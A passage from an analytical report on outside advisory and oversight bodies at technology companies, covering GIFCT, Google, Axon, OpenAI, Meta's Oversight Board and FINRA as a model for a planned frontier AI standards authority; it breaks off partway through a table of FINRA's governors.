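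GIFCT praises the committee in general terms, crediting it with a "vital role" in bringing different groups together and providing strategic advice. In GIFCT's *A Thank-You Note to IAC Chair Ghayda Hassan* (2025), staff and board thanked Hassan for laying the committee's foundations and establishing its procedures, but did not mention any decision that its advice had changed. GIFCT has been more specific about other outside advice. GIFCT's *2025* (2025) attributes that year's overhaul of its emergency procedures partly to an independent review and a working group with members from outside the industry. The committee may also have contributed, since it had made those procedures one of its priorities for 2025.

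Neither of the committee's annual reports describes the board reversing a decision on the committee's advice. The committee seems to have had most influence over how GIFCT organised its work, and least over who ran GIFCT and which companies it admitted. This matches placation, the fifth rung of Arnstein's ladder.

### A new council in 2026

In August 2026 GIFCT's *Governance* page listed a chair, a vice-chair, ten civil-society members, six governments and two international bodies on the advisory committee. If the chair and vice-chair count as non-governmental members, the committee exactly met its 60% minimum, with 12 of 20 seats. By November GIFCT listed only three civil-society members, but still listed all eight governments and international bodies. By the same count, non-governmental members then held five of 13 seats, or 38%.

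GIFCT published the new list without an explanation. Members' terms may have ended while it prepared to replace the committee, in which case the imbalance could be brief. On 18 November 2026 it announced a new Independent Advisory Council, and it has described the change as a move to a "more flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven model".

A more flexible council could bring in specialists when GIFCT needs them and spend less time on its own procedures, which took up much of the committee's early effort. But it could also let GIFCT choose different advisers for each question and avoid those who had given unwelcome answers. The committee spent years securing a right to board papers and formal replies, and the new council will be weaker than the committee if it does not keep that right.

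## Advisory boards at single companies: Google, Axon and OpenAI

A company can also set up an advisory board on its own, in which case it chooses every member, sets the agenda and can close the board whenever it likes. If the company disagrees with its advisers, they can appeal only to the public, whereas outsiders who advise a joint body may find that one company takes their side when the others do not. The boards at Google, Axon and OpenAI could only advise, unlike Meta's Oversight Board, which can bind the company on some matters.

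A company can show an unreleased product to its own advisory board, which can then object to a particular plan, but it is unlikely to show one to a joint body that its competitors control. The results of a company board's advice are also easier to check than those of the Partnership on AI's industry-wide guidance, because if advisers tell a company not to build a product, anyone can see later whether the company built it.

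### Google's council of 2019

Google announced its eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that the council would consider some of the hardest questions arising under the ethical principles Google had adopted the year before, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. He planned four meetings in 2019, starting in April, and a published report on the discussions.

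| Member | Position in 2019 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Acquisti | Professor, Carnegie Mellon University | Behavioural economics and privacy |
| Bubacarr Bah | Senior researcher, African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, South Africa | Applied mathematics |
| Joanna Bryson | Associate professor, University of Bath | Psychology and AI |
| William Burns | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Diplomacy |
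| De Kai | Professor, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Language processing |
| Luciano Floridi | Professor, University of Oxford | Philosophy and digital ethics |
| Dyan Gibbens | Chief executive, Trumbull | Unmanned systems |
| Kay Coles James | President, Heritage Foundation | Public policy |

Google picked all eight members. In his post, Walker gave their qualifications but did not explain how the company had found them or what it was looking for beyond "diverse perspectives". A longer document with the members' biographies (Google, 2019) was no more specific. The members were to speak for themselves, not for their institutions, so none of them answered to any group outside the company.

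The appointment of James, who led a conservative think tank, caused the controversy. On 1 April, Google employees published an open letter asking the company to remove her because of what they described as her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views (Fortune, 2019). Almost a thousand people had signed by then, including academics and others from outside Google, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). Acquisti had already withdrawn, writing on Twitter at the end of March that the council was not the right forum for him to work on fairness and rights in AI.

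Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and apparently before it had met. In a note added to Walker's post, the company said that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that it would find "different ways of getting outside opinions". It did not say whether it agreed with the employees about James.

### Political balance and representation

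There is a good case for putting a prominent conservative on a council like Google's. People of every political view use Google's products. Five of the eight members were academics, and a council of only academics might well share many assumptions with Google's staff. Conservative legislators could also have easily dismissed its conclusions. James had worked in local, state and federal government, so she probably knew more than most of the other members about how officials would react to Google's plans. She would also have been only one of eight members, and the council had no power to make decisions.

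The employees' objection is stronger because one of the council's announced subjects was fairness in machine learning, and unfair systems harm some people more than others. If a facial recognition system makes more mistakes about trans people, for instance, they have more at stake than most of the people debating it. Google had given a seat to someone many of the signatories considered hostile to trans people and immigrants, but had not given one to anyone chosen by either group.

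Political balance and representation lead to different lists of members. A company that wants balance picks people from across the country's range of political opinion. To get representation, it asks the people affected by its decisions to send somebody. For a council on police use of facial recognition, balance might mean a conservative and a progressive from two Washington think tanks, while representation might mean somebody from a neighbourhood where the police make many stops, and perhaps a victim of crime. Those two could easily have mixed politics, so a company can pursue both aims at once, but achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

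Groups such as trans people and immigrants are hard to represent because they do not elect a spokesperson, and the head of a campaign group may hold views that many of them reject. Even at GNI, where the NGOs select their own directors, ordinary internet users do not elect the NGOs.

Removing James, as the signatories wanted, would also have deprived the council of its best-known conservative and given Google's staff a say over advisers who were supposed to come from outside. Google could instead have added members, but it had published no criteria for choosing members, so it had no stated basis for defending James's appointment or assessing a ninth or tenth member.

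### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon makes Taser stun guns and sells equipment and software to police. For several years its AI Ethics Board, chaired by law professor Barry Friedman, included experts on technology, policing and privacy. Members who later resigned described the board's power as "advisory only", but Axon had committed to consulting it.

By those members' account, the board was quite effective at first. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits it with influencing Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. The board also got the company to promote laws on licence plate readers and to set up a separate coalition of community leaders. The nine members had given years to the board and would naturally like to think it had achieved something, but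 they were writing to explain why they had lost faith in Axon, which gave them a reason to play down the company's good decisions.

In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a narrow pilot study of drones armed with Tasers, which police would use only where a drone might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot. Its members had noted that Axon had not considered all the safety risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Company ethics board members resign over plan to arm drones with Tasers*. They knew the company might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls that a responsible pilot would need. They had also started a public report about the proposal.

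In May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced plans to develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. It would install them in advance in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras that could stream live video. The board had voted on a tool for police officers to use in rare situations, whereas the new plan called for permanent installations, including in schools. The plan also relied on constant live surveillance, which the board had warned Axon against for years.

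Before the announcement, members had pleaded with Axon to hold back. Nine of them announced their resignations on 6 June. They wrote that many of them saw the company as "trading on the tragedy of the Uvalde and Buffalo shootings", and that it had bypassed its commitment to consult them. They also thought the drones had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings.

Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, rejected the charge of exploiting the shootings. He had called for "a robust public discussion" about how to introduce such drones ethically (Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*). He told the Associated Press that the idea belonged in the public conversation about school safety and could save lives (MPR News, 2022, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). After the resignations, he called it "unfortunate" that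 the members had left "before we heard or had a chance to address their technical questions" and promised to keep seeking diverse perspectives.

Smith had a point about public discussion. A dozen experts are not the public, and parents and teachers have a better claim than law professors to be heard about drones in schools. Announcing an idea years before there is a product also gives people more time to object than developing it in secret. Friedman replied that the public dialogue "was really just jumping over the head of the board", as quoted in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He accepted that school shootings were a crisis, but said Axon had no need to hurry because it would not have anything ready for a couple of years. This seems right, since Axon could have spent a month with its board and still had its public discussion, with the board's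 report available to everyone who took part.

The members do not seem to have resigned simply over the vote. Nine resigned, but only eight had voted against the pilot. Press reports disagree on whether the board had 12 members or 13. If it had 12, at least one of the nine had voted for the pilot or had not voted against it. If it had 13, the ninth may have missed the vote. The members also acknowledged that Axon had rejected their advice before, and they had stayed. They resigned this time because Axon announced a much larger plan without the promised consultation.

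Axon paused the project as the resignations became public. Its announcement had been "intended to initiate a conversation", the company explained in a statement quoted in Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). The resignations probably contributed, but they were not the only pressure on Axon. EFF thanked the many people who had protested on social media as well as the board. (One of the nine, Jennifer Lynch, worked for EFF but served on the board in a personal capacity.)

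Pausing the project also did not commit Axon to abandoning it. Reilly reports in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that Axon later bought a maker of military drones. The purchase shows that Axon was still interested in drones, though not that it had revived the plan for schools. By then it had formed a new group of advisers, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. The nine people who had argued most publicly about Taser drones were no longer in a position to ask Axon why it wanted the drone maker.

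### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI set up its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI while under pressure over ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable people. The New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died, according to an extract in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

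The company announced the council on 14 October 2025. Its members would "advise us, pose questions and help define" healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). They would have regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. OpenAI acknowledged the limits of the council's role, writing "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". It said it would share "what comes out of this work" but did not promise to publish the council's advice or respond to it.

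OpenAI had already consulted many of the council's members informally that year. When it made the arrangement formal, it looked for more people in psychology, psychiatry and the study of how people use computers. The council had eight members in early 2026, but by June OpenAI's page listed six, without explaining the difference. Four of the six worked at universities, one was the chief scientist of a non-profit concerned with children and AI, and one a former paediatrician who had run a health foundation. They knew a great deal about teenagers and people in distress, but none represented parents, young users or the families who were suing the company.

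Some of their advice had visible results. Individual members helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and OpenAI credits them with changing the tone of those messages. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says the company also worked closely with council members on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. These are OpenAI's own accounts, but they are specific enough to be useful. In both cases, OpenAI had decided to build a protective feature and wanted help doing it well.

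On adult content, by contrast, the council advised OpenAI not to go ahead. Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. The council had held its first session the week before. OpenAI said the early discussions were about what well-being is and how ChatGPT might help people in their daily lives, and did not mention erotica. The announcement surprised even the company's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

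Altman defended the decision as a matter of freedom. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to the way society treats R-rated films, protecting the young and giving adults latitude. He had also argued that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful to the many users without them. In November, a month after announcing the feature, OpenAI said it would ask the new council how erotica might affect users' well-being, according to the same New York Times extract.

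OpenAI briefed the council on its plans in January 2026, and the members objected unanimously, the Wall Street Journal later reported. They argued that erotic conversations could lead people to depend on ChatGPT emotionally in an unhealthy way, and that children would find ways to access them. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company told the council it meant to proceed.

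The second argument rested partly on the error rate of the age-guessing software OpenAI planned to use to keep children out. At one point the software mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that rate would have classed as many as 12 million of them as adults, though not all would have looked for erotica. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. A spokesperson also stressed that the feature would produce only text, and called this smut rather than pornography.

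Neither reply dealt with emotional dependence. Months of text conversation could foster attachment at least as well as a picture, and even a perfect age check would not protect a lonely adult. Early in March OpenAI postponed the feature again. "We still believe in the principle of treating adults like adults," the company said in a statement quoted by Futurism, "but getting the experience right will take more time."

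On 26 March OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely. It wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before making a decision, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

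The council may have influenced the pause, since OpenAI promised research on the subject of the council's first warning, but other people had objected too. Reuters' *OpenAI indefinitely pauses plans to release erotic chatbot, FT says* (2026) attributed the decision to concerns among employees and investors and a wish to focus on core products, and did not mention the advisers. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) included the advisers among the causes but suggested that the investors may have been decisive, because they saw a "relatively small upside" in a product that could damage the company's reputation. Engineers were also struggling to train models to write erotica without including illegal scenarios. OpenAI cancelled its video app, Sora, in the same week, which suggests that it was cutting side projects in general.

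The advisers may have influenced the investors and employees indirectly, through the press. Their "suicide coach" warning was the sort of phrase an investor would remember, and it appeared in the press less than two weeks before OpenAI shelved the feature. If the coverage did influence them, the council's advice had more effect after a newspaper printed it than at the January meeting.

OpenAI was entitled to disagree with its council. The members were specialists in mental health and child development, so they were likely to see the risks of erotica more readily than its value to adults who wanted it. OpenAI had not appointed them to decide what adults may read, and a company that always obeyed such a council would probably make a very cautious product. But OpenAI could have explained in January why it thought the benefits outweighed a danger that all its advisers saw, and it has not published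 an explanation.

### Selection, timing, publication and resignation

Each company chose its own advisers, yet at two of the three the advisers opposed the company. This counts against the crudest version of ethics washing, in which a company simply hires people who will agree with it. OpenAI's council is the more striking case, because a company that picks its own panel has every chance to include a sympathetic member, and no one on the council voted OpenAI's way. Axon's 8–4 split is a better sign of variety, since the members evidently disagreed about the evidence and could still reach a recommendation. Google's council did not get far enough for its members to disagree. Its difficulty was that outsiders did not accept its membership, which Google could easily have learned beforehand by publishing selection criteria or inviting nominations.

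Axon and OpenAI announced products before hearing their advisers' views on them. If advisers object early, the company loses only some planning work. Once its chief executive has promised the product to the public, accepting the same objection means an embarrassing retreat, so the advisers have to be much more persuasive. Altman's post came about three months before the council's briefing. Axon consulted its board early, on the pilot, but then changed the proposal so much that the earlier consultation hardly applied. A promise to consult therefore does little unless it also covers major changes to the original plan.

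None of the three boards had published its advice on the disputed question by the time the company acted. Google's council was to produce a report after its meetings, Axon's board had only begun to write one, and OpenAI's had announced no plan to write one. The public learned of the 8–4 vote from people who were resigning and of the January objection from a newspaper. If Axon's board had finished its report in May, journalists covering the announcement on 2 June could have quoted its reasons in their first stories.

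Companies can fairly object that they would share less with advisers who publish. Axon's board members valued learning about products that the company was only considering, and Axon is unlikely to have given them that access if they had written up every meeting. A company could address this concern by letting its advisers publish on the day it announces a product, when the product is no longer secret.

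Resignation was the strongest power that Axon's advisers had. It worked partly because nine people left together with a signed statement, four days after the announcement, while reporters were still covering the story. When Acquisti withdrew alone from Google's council, his departure attracted less notice than the employees' letter. But advisers can resign only once, and the nine gave up their view of Axon's future products, their unfinished report and any influence over the next decision. The members who stayed had to deal with a company that now knew it could manage without those who had left.

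## Meta's Oversight Board: public consultation on the design and money held in trust

Meta's Oversight Board is a group of outside experts who decide whether the company was right to remove or leave up particular posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It also recommends changes to Meta's content rules.

The Board's money is held in a trust, and Meta cannot withdraw it. Before setting up the Board, Meta, then called Facebook, asked the public how to design it. The founders of the Frontier Model Forum also promised a consultation but never reported holding one.

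### The consultation of 2019

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced a plan for the Board in November 2018, after the law professor Noah Feldman had proposed a kind of supreme court for the company. Facebook's *Draft Charter* (2019) followed two months later, with 11 questions for the public. Four concerned the Board's size, the choice of its first members and their successors, and the length of their terms. Others covered how cases would reach the Board, which ones it should take, and how it could understand local cultures, stay independent and keep to its values. The last two concerned how much it should publish and how it could keep its rulings consistent. Facebook suggested an answer to each question so that people could respond to a specific proposal.

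Facebook (2019) published the results in June. It had held six two-day workshops for about 40 people each and 22 smaller roundtables. More than 650 people from 88 countries attended these and other public meetings, and Facebook spoke to over 250 more people individually. An online questionnaire, open for eight weeks in 13 languages, drew 1,206 responses, and 138 of those respondents also wrote essays. At many of the meetings, participants acted as Board members and debated difficult cases from Facebook's own files, such as a list of male academics whom a user had accused of sexual misconduct.

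That makes about 2,100 people, a large number for a consultation on one organisation's charter but a very small share of the company's more than two billion users. The questionnaire's respondents were also self-selected, so its percentages do not show what users in general wanted. The written objections were probably more useful to Facebook than the percentages.

Facebook released the essays whose authors agreed to publication, along with statements from campaign groups. In *Facebook Releases an Update on Its Oversight Board*, Douek and Klonick (2019) described "almost 250 pages" of material but found few answers in it about what Facebook would do. Facebook gave those answers in September in the final *Oversight Board Charter* (2019). Its *Capturing Feedback* (2019), published at the same time, listed each draft question with the comments received, the final wording and the company's reasons,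 which comes close to a reasoned response to the whole consultation.

| Subject | Draft, January 2019 | Charter, September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| First members | Facebook chooses them all | Facebook chooses the co-chairs, who choose the rest jointly with Facebook |
| Removing a member | Facebook, if the member violates the terms of appointment | The trustees, for breaking the code of conduct but never for a ruling |
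| Members' terms | Three years, renewable once | Three years, renewable twice |
| Money | Facebook pays, possibly through a separate entity | Facebook pays through an independent trust |
| Panels that hear cases | No regional requirement | At least one member from the region concerned |
| Earlier rulings | Panels check for consistency | "Highly persuasive" in similar cases |
| Policy recommendations | Facebook may use the Board's decisions when it makes policy | Facebook must consider recommendations and report publicly on what it did |

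The last change matters most for other governance bodies. The draft had not required Facebook to explain in public why it accepted or refused a recommendation, and several groups had told the company it should at least do that. GIFCT's operating board, by contrast, does not have to publish its replies to its advisers.

In its September summary, Facebook credited public feedback for three features that were already in its January draft: both users and Facebook could bring cases, the Board would have its own staff, and it would publish its rulings. The consultation may have made Facebook more committed to these features, but people who read only the summary would overestimate how much public feedback had changed the charter.

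A proposal for a separate committee to select the first members came up at all six workshops. Facebook did not adopt it, wanting to avoid "selecting a board to select a board". Some participants agreed with Facebook, since it would still have been "picking the pickers". The compromise gave Facebook a large say in the first appointments and a much smaller one in later ones. A committee of the Board would choose later members from candidates anyone could propose, and no outside constituency elects members.

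### What Facebook did not put up for discussion

Facebook had settled the Board's scope before it consulted the public. The Board would rule on individual pieces of content, could not order anything illegal, and would leave Facebook "ultimately responsible" for policy. In January 2019, Clegg wrote in *Charting a Course for an Oversight Board for Content Decisions* that the company had already proposed "a basic scope and structure" and was looking for help with decisions such as the number of members and how to select cases.

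People raised the closed questions anyway and, according to Facebook, asked for the Board to hear disputes about privacy, political advertising, artificial intelligence and the ranking of posts in users' feeds. Ranking affects far more speech than deletion does, because it influences how many people see the posts that Facebook leaves up. A group of Latin American and Caribbean organisations wanted the Board to have direct power over Facebook's content policies. ARTICLE 19's *Facebook oversight board* continued to argue instead for self-regulation through an open body with many kinds of participants. ARTICLE 19 had separately proposed a "Social Media Council" for the whole industry.

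Facebook had reasons to keep the scope narrow. Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, argued that content disputes were hard enough for a new institution, and some participants doubted that outside experts knew enough about the company's systems to write its policies. A board that tried to review everything in its first year might well have failed. These are reasons to start small, but Facebook could still have asked the public when and how the scope should grow.

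None of Facebook's 11 questions was about how much money the Board should receive or for how long. Facebook did ask how to keep members independent, and respondents sensibly suggested putting the money in a trust. They had less reason to discuss what would happen when the trust ran low.

Twenty-seven civil society groups and individuals welcomed the process in a joint statement, while another commentator called it "not nearly iterative enough, nor transparent enough" to make the Board legitimate. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, observed that the charter incorporated much of the feedback but left some important issues unsettled. Participants had no vote on the charter, so the process ranks only as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. It was a good example of consultation, though, because anyone could compare the draft, the comments and the result.

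### How the trust works

Meta pays into the Oversight Board Trust, which funds a separate company that runs the Board's operations. The trustees approve the budget and arrange the members' pay, which they may not withhold because of a ruling. According to the Oversight Board, Meta's contributions are irrevocable, and the trust can spend them only on funding, managing and overseeing the Board.

Meta's first contribution, announced in 2019, was $130 million. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta committed another $150 million in 2022 and, in 2024, at least $30 million a year for three years. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the Board's co-chair, Carozza, announced a "top-up" in May 2026 to pay for the Board's work through 2028. Carozza did not give the amount, but heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board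 receives another 13 million US dollars* cites Reuters for the $13 million figure. If Meta pays everything it has promised, the total will be at least $383 million.

The Oversight Board's trust is the clearest example of ring-fenced funding among the bodies that technology companies have set up to check themselves, though it solves only part of the problem. Meta cannot take back the money it has given, but it can decline to give more. If a trust receives enough for three years, an unwelcome ruling in the first year puts nobody's job at risk. By the third year, the staff know they will lose their jobs unless the donor pays again, which puts pressure on them even if the donor makes no threats. Only an endowment large enough to cover the costs from its investment returns would end the need for renewal, and it would have to be many times the yearly budget.

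In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told the Board's members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. Meta had already cut funding significantly that year and signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff were "bracing for another round of layoffs". If Meta is keeping its promise of at least $30 million a year, it must have been paying more than that before the cuts.

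The $13 million top-up in May postponed the problem. At $30 million a year, it would last about five months, so the Board will probably have to spend much less in 2028 unless the trust has built up reserves. The payment does not necessarily change any plan to end funding afterwards, according to *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028*. The Board also had only 20 members in July (Oversight Board, 2026), about half the 40 or so that Facebook expected in the 2019 charter.

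### What binds Meta and what does not

The Board's ruling on a post binds Meta, which must promptly restore or remove the post unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also examine whether it can feasibly apply the ruling to identical posts that remain on its services in a similar context. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists three kinds of binding decision: full reviews, short decisions for cases in which Meta has already reversed its original decision, and rapid decisions for emergencies.

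The Board can attach policy recommendations to a ruling or include them in an advisory opinion, which Meta can request on a broader question. The recommendations do not bind Meta, but the company must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

The Board therefore has the most power over individual posts, where its decisions affect the fewest people. Facebook was already making millions of content decisions a week in 2019, and the Board can review only a tiny fraction of the disputes that users send it, sometimes taking months over one. A ruling may matter a great deal to the person who wrote the post, but it does little for anyone else unless Meta also accepts the Board's recommendations to change a rule or a piece of software.

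The law article *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* criticizes the Board as a made-up body that "exists at the whim of its creator", and argues that its rulings "technically bind no one" because it has no formal legal authority. On this view, the Board looks like a court and cites international human rights law, but the effect of its rulings depends on Meta's willingness to follow them.

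The Board has replied to sceptics in general, but not to this article by name. In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, the Board maintains that Meta has kept both its promises, to carry out rulings and to answer recommendations. It also argues that no other outside body can question the company and get answers. It concedes that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

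That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the Board has achieved nothing, and Meta would do some damage to its reputation if it stopped following rulings after five years. But the critics are concerned with who can end the arrangement, and Meta could close the Board by letting the funding lapse, without breaking any promise it has made.

### How many recommendations Meta has carried out

Meta has implemented 75% of the Oversight Board's more than 300 recommendations, by the Board's own count. The Board's data team tracks implementation using its own method, which requires proof from Meta, and publishes its assessments. This is better than accepting Meta's word, but the team still depends on Meta for much of the evidence, and the Board has an interest in reporting a high figure.

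Meta's separate count, in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), shows that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. The report gives no overall rate of implementation. An appendix from Meta sorts 89 recommendations by current status.

| Meta's label | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Complete | 21 |
| In progress | 49 |
| Long term | 17 |
| No further updates | 2 |

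The share marked complete, 24%, is not comparable with the Board's 75%, because the appendix leaves out most of the older recommendations. But the Board is probably counting generously, by including recommendations that Meta has adopted only in part or is still working on. If the appendix includes everything still under way, 66 of the 326 recommendations are unfinished, which leaves 260. To reach 75% with finished work alone, Meta would need to have carried out about 245 of those 260 and refused or dropped only about 15. The Board acknowledges that Meta has sometimes declined. *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, a news report from April 2026, likewise describes the 75% as the share for which Meta agreed to "at least some changes".

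A count also gives a minor clarification the same weight as a major reform, so individual cases are more informative. The Board recommended that Meta stop automatically removing posts in which the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", referred to people on the company's list of dangerous individuals. Meta had removed more content for this word than for any other. After Meta made most of the changes, the Board's data team found 19.5% more daily posts containing the word among those with over 50,000 views. News events could account for some of the increase, but an increase is what one would expect if Meta had stopped deleting such posts.

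Another recommendation led Meta to offer first-time offenders a short lesson on the rule they had broken instead of a penalty. Nearly three million people began the lesson in the first three months of 2025, and more than 80% completed it. But Meta has not provided the regular public data the Board requested on how accurately it enforces its rules against violence and incitement. The Board made that request after Meta had wrongly removed posts about abortion.

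These examples are stronger evidence of influence than anything the Partnership on AI or GIFCT's advisory committee has published, because they identify the rule or product, the advice and the change, and often include a measurement. The public reply helps make such evidence possible, because outsiders can later check what the company did against what it said it would do.

### Meta's policy changes of January 2025

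In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and dropped some hate speech rules that protected immigrants and LGBTQ people. It also stopped looking for many kinds of rule-breaking and began relying on users to report them, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*. Zuckerberg presented the changes as a return to free expression, saying the old system had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship".

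It is unclear how much Meta had told the Board beforehand. In April the Board complained that the company had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". According to InnovationAus, it also noted that Meta had published nothing about whether it had first examined the effects on human rights. TheWrap concluded that the Board wished it had been more involved. Meta had evidently not put the plan through the advisory process it uses for other broad policy questions.

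Meta changed the rules for billions of posts without the Board's advice. This does not seem to have broken the charter, under which Meta "may request policy guidance" but does not have to. Meta is still bound by the Board's rulings on individual posts and had promised to answer its recommendations, but neither commitment covered this change.

The Board responded as an independent body should. It publicly criticised its only funder over changes Zuckerberg had personally backed, and urged Meta to assess their "potential adverse effects". Later in 2025, Meta asked the Board whether and how to extend Community Notes to other countries. This system of user-written corrections had replaced fact-checkers in the United States. The question was useful, but Meta asked it only after making the main decision in the United States.

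The cuts to the Board's funding came the following year. There is no public evidence that they were punishment, though the timing might suggest it. Platformer linked them to Meta's shift from human moderators to automated systems and to the cost of building data centres for AI. The reduced funding did not stop the Board from criticising Meta. In September, less than four months after the top-up, Bell (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* that the Board had called those rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate".

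### From social media to AI companies

In 2019 Clegg wrote that the Board was not designed to hear decisions about artificial intelligence, but by 2026 it was looking for a role in that field. Its work for Meta already involved AI, since many disputed posts now contain AI-generated images or video, and its recommendations had led Meta to label such material. The Board, which already reviewed Meta's decisions about posts, also began a trial in which it reviews decisions to disable accounts.

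In July the Board published a study of how often ten commercial AI models from six providers refused to help with political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests involving countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those involving countries with stronger protections, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*. The gap suggests that one government's censorship may limit what people elsewhere can get from a chatbot. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, saw the study as part of an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta.

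On 1 October the Oversight Board announced research to guide the whole industry on using language models to moderate content, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The same day it addressed an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

AI companies can ignore all of this, because they have not promised to obey the Board or even to respond to it. The need for Meta's consent is one obstacle to a closer arrangement. Some AI companies had privately shown interest in working with the Board, but Meta had so far declined to go ahead, according to *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. Meta has considerable control over such a move because any amendment to the charter needs its agreement, as well as majorities of the trustees and the Board. One option in the negotiations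 was for the trust to create a new entity that would do similar work for other platforms.

More clients would make the Board less dependent on Meta. If four companies paid equal shares, the Board would lose a quarter of its income, not all of it, if one left. But the companies could still leave together, and a board that needed to attract new clients would have a reason to judge companies leniently.

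The Board's binding power would also be hard to transfer to AI. It works for social media because disputes are about individual posts, and Meta can restore one without changing anything else. An AI company's most important decisions, such as whether to release a new model, can't be split into individual cases. They resemble the policy changes of January 2025, on which Meta kept the final say.

Meta's duty to reply to the Board would transfer more easily to AI companies. An essay in Tech Policy Press on what AI companies can learn from the Board recommends publishing an oversight body's decisions, how it reached them and how the company responded. An AI company could promise to answer its advisers publicly within 60 days, or before it releases a model, and still make the final decision itself.

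## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and its model, FINRA

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would set common standards for testing the most capable AI models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it from the industry, which no AI industry body can do. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA, but SAFA would have no government supervisor under the latest reported version of the companies' plan.

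### How FINRA raises its money

FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and the 630,000 people registered to work for them. Its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) shows operating revenue of $1.66 billion for 2025, roughly 550 times the Frontier Model Forum's. About 60% came from regulatory fees, such as charges on firms' income, staff and trading. Another 23% came from services such as registrations and qualification exams, and 17% came from contract work such as monitoring trading for stock exchanges.

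Under its *By-Laws of the Corporation*, FINRA estimates its annual costs and sets fees to cover them. A firm that doesn't pay can lose its membership after 15 days' notice. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to belong, so a firm under investigation cannot retaliate by withholding its fees. Even the Oversight Board's trust lacks this protection, because Meta can decline to add money to it.

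Members as a group can still gain when FINRA has money left over. In 2025 FINRA's board approved $150 million in rebates to them, about twice the $74.2 million in fines FINRA imposed that year. FINRA explains the rebates by its policy of breaking even over time, and most of its surplus came from investments. A non-profit has no obvious need to keep a surplus, but the board could have spent it on more inspections, and the firms that would have faced those inspections hold seats on the board.

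FINRA tries to avoid depending on fines. Its operating budget assumes that it will impose none, and staff pay does not depend on them, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. The board or its finance committee must separately approve any use of the money, and only for four purposes: one-off projects that improve oversight or compliance, education and training, projects needed to meet new legal or audit requirements, and topping up low reserves. Fines were only about 4% of net revenue in 2025.

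### Public governors

FINRA's by-laws call for 16 to 25 governors and require public governors, who come from outside the industry, to outnumber industry governors. The by-laws also specify ten industry seats, so there must be at least 11 public seats.

| Governors | Seats | How they get the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms (500 or more registered people) | 3 | Large firms elect them |
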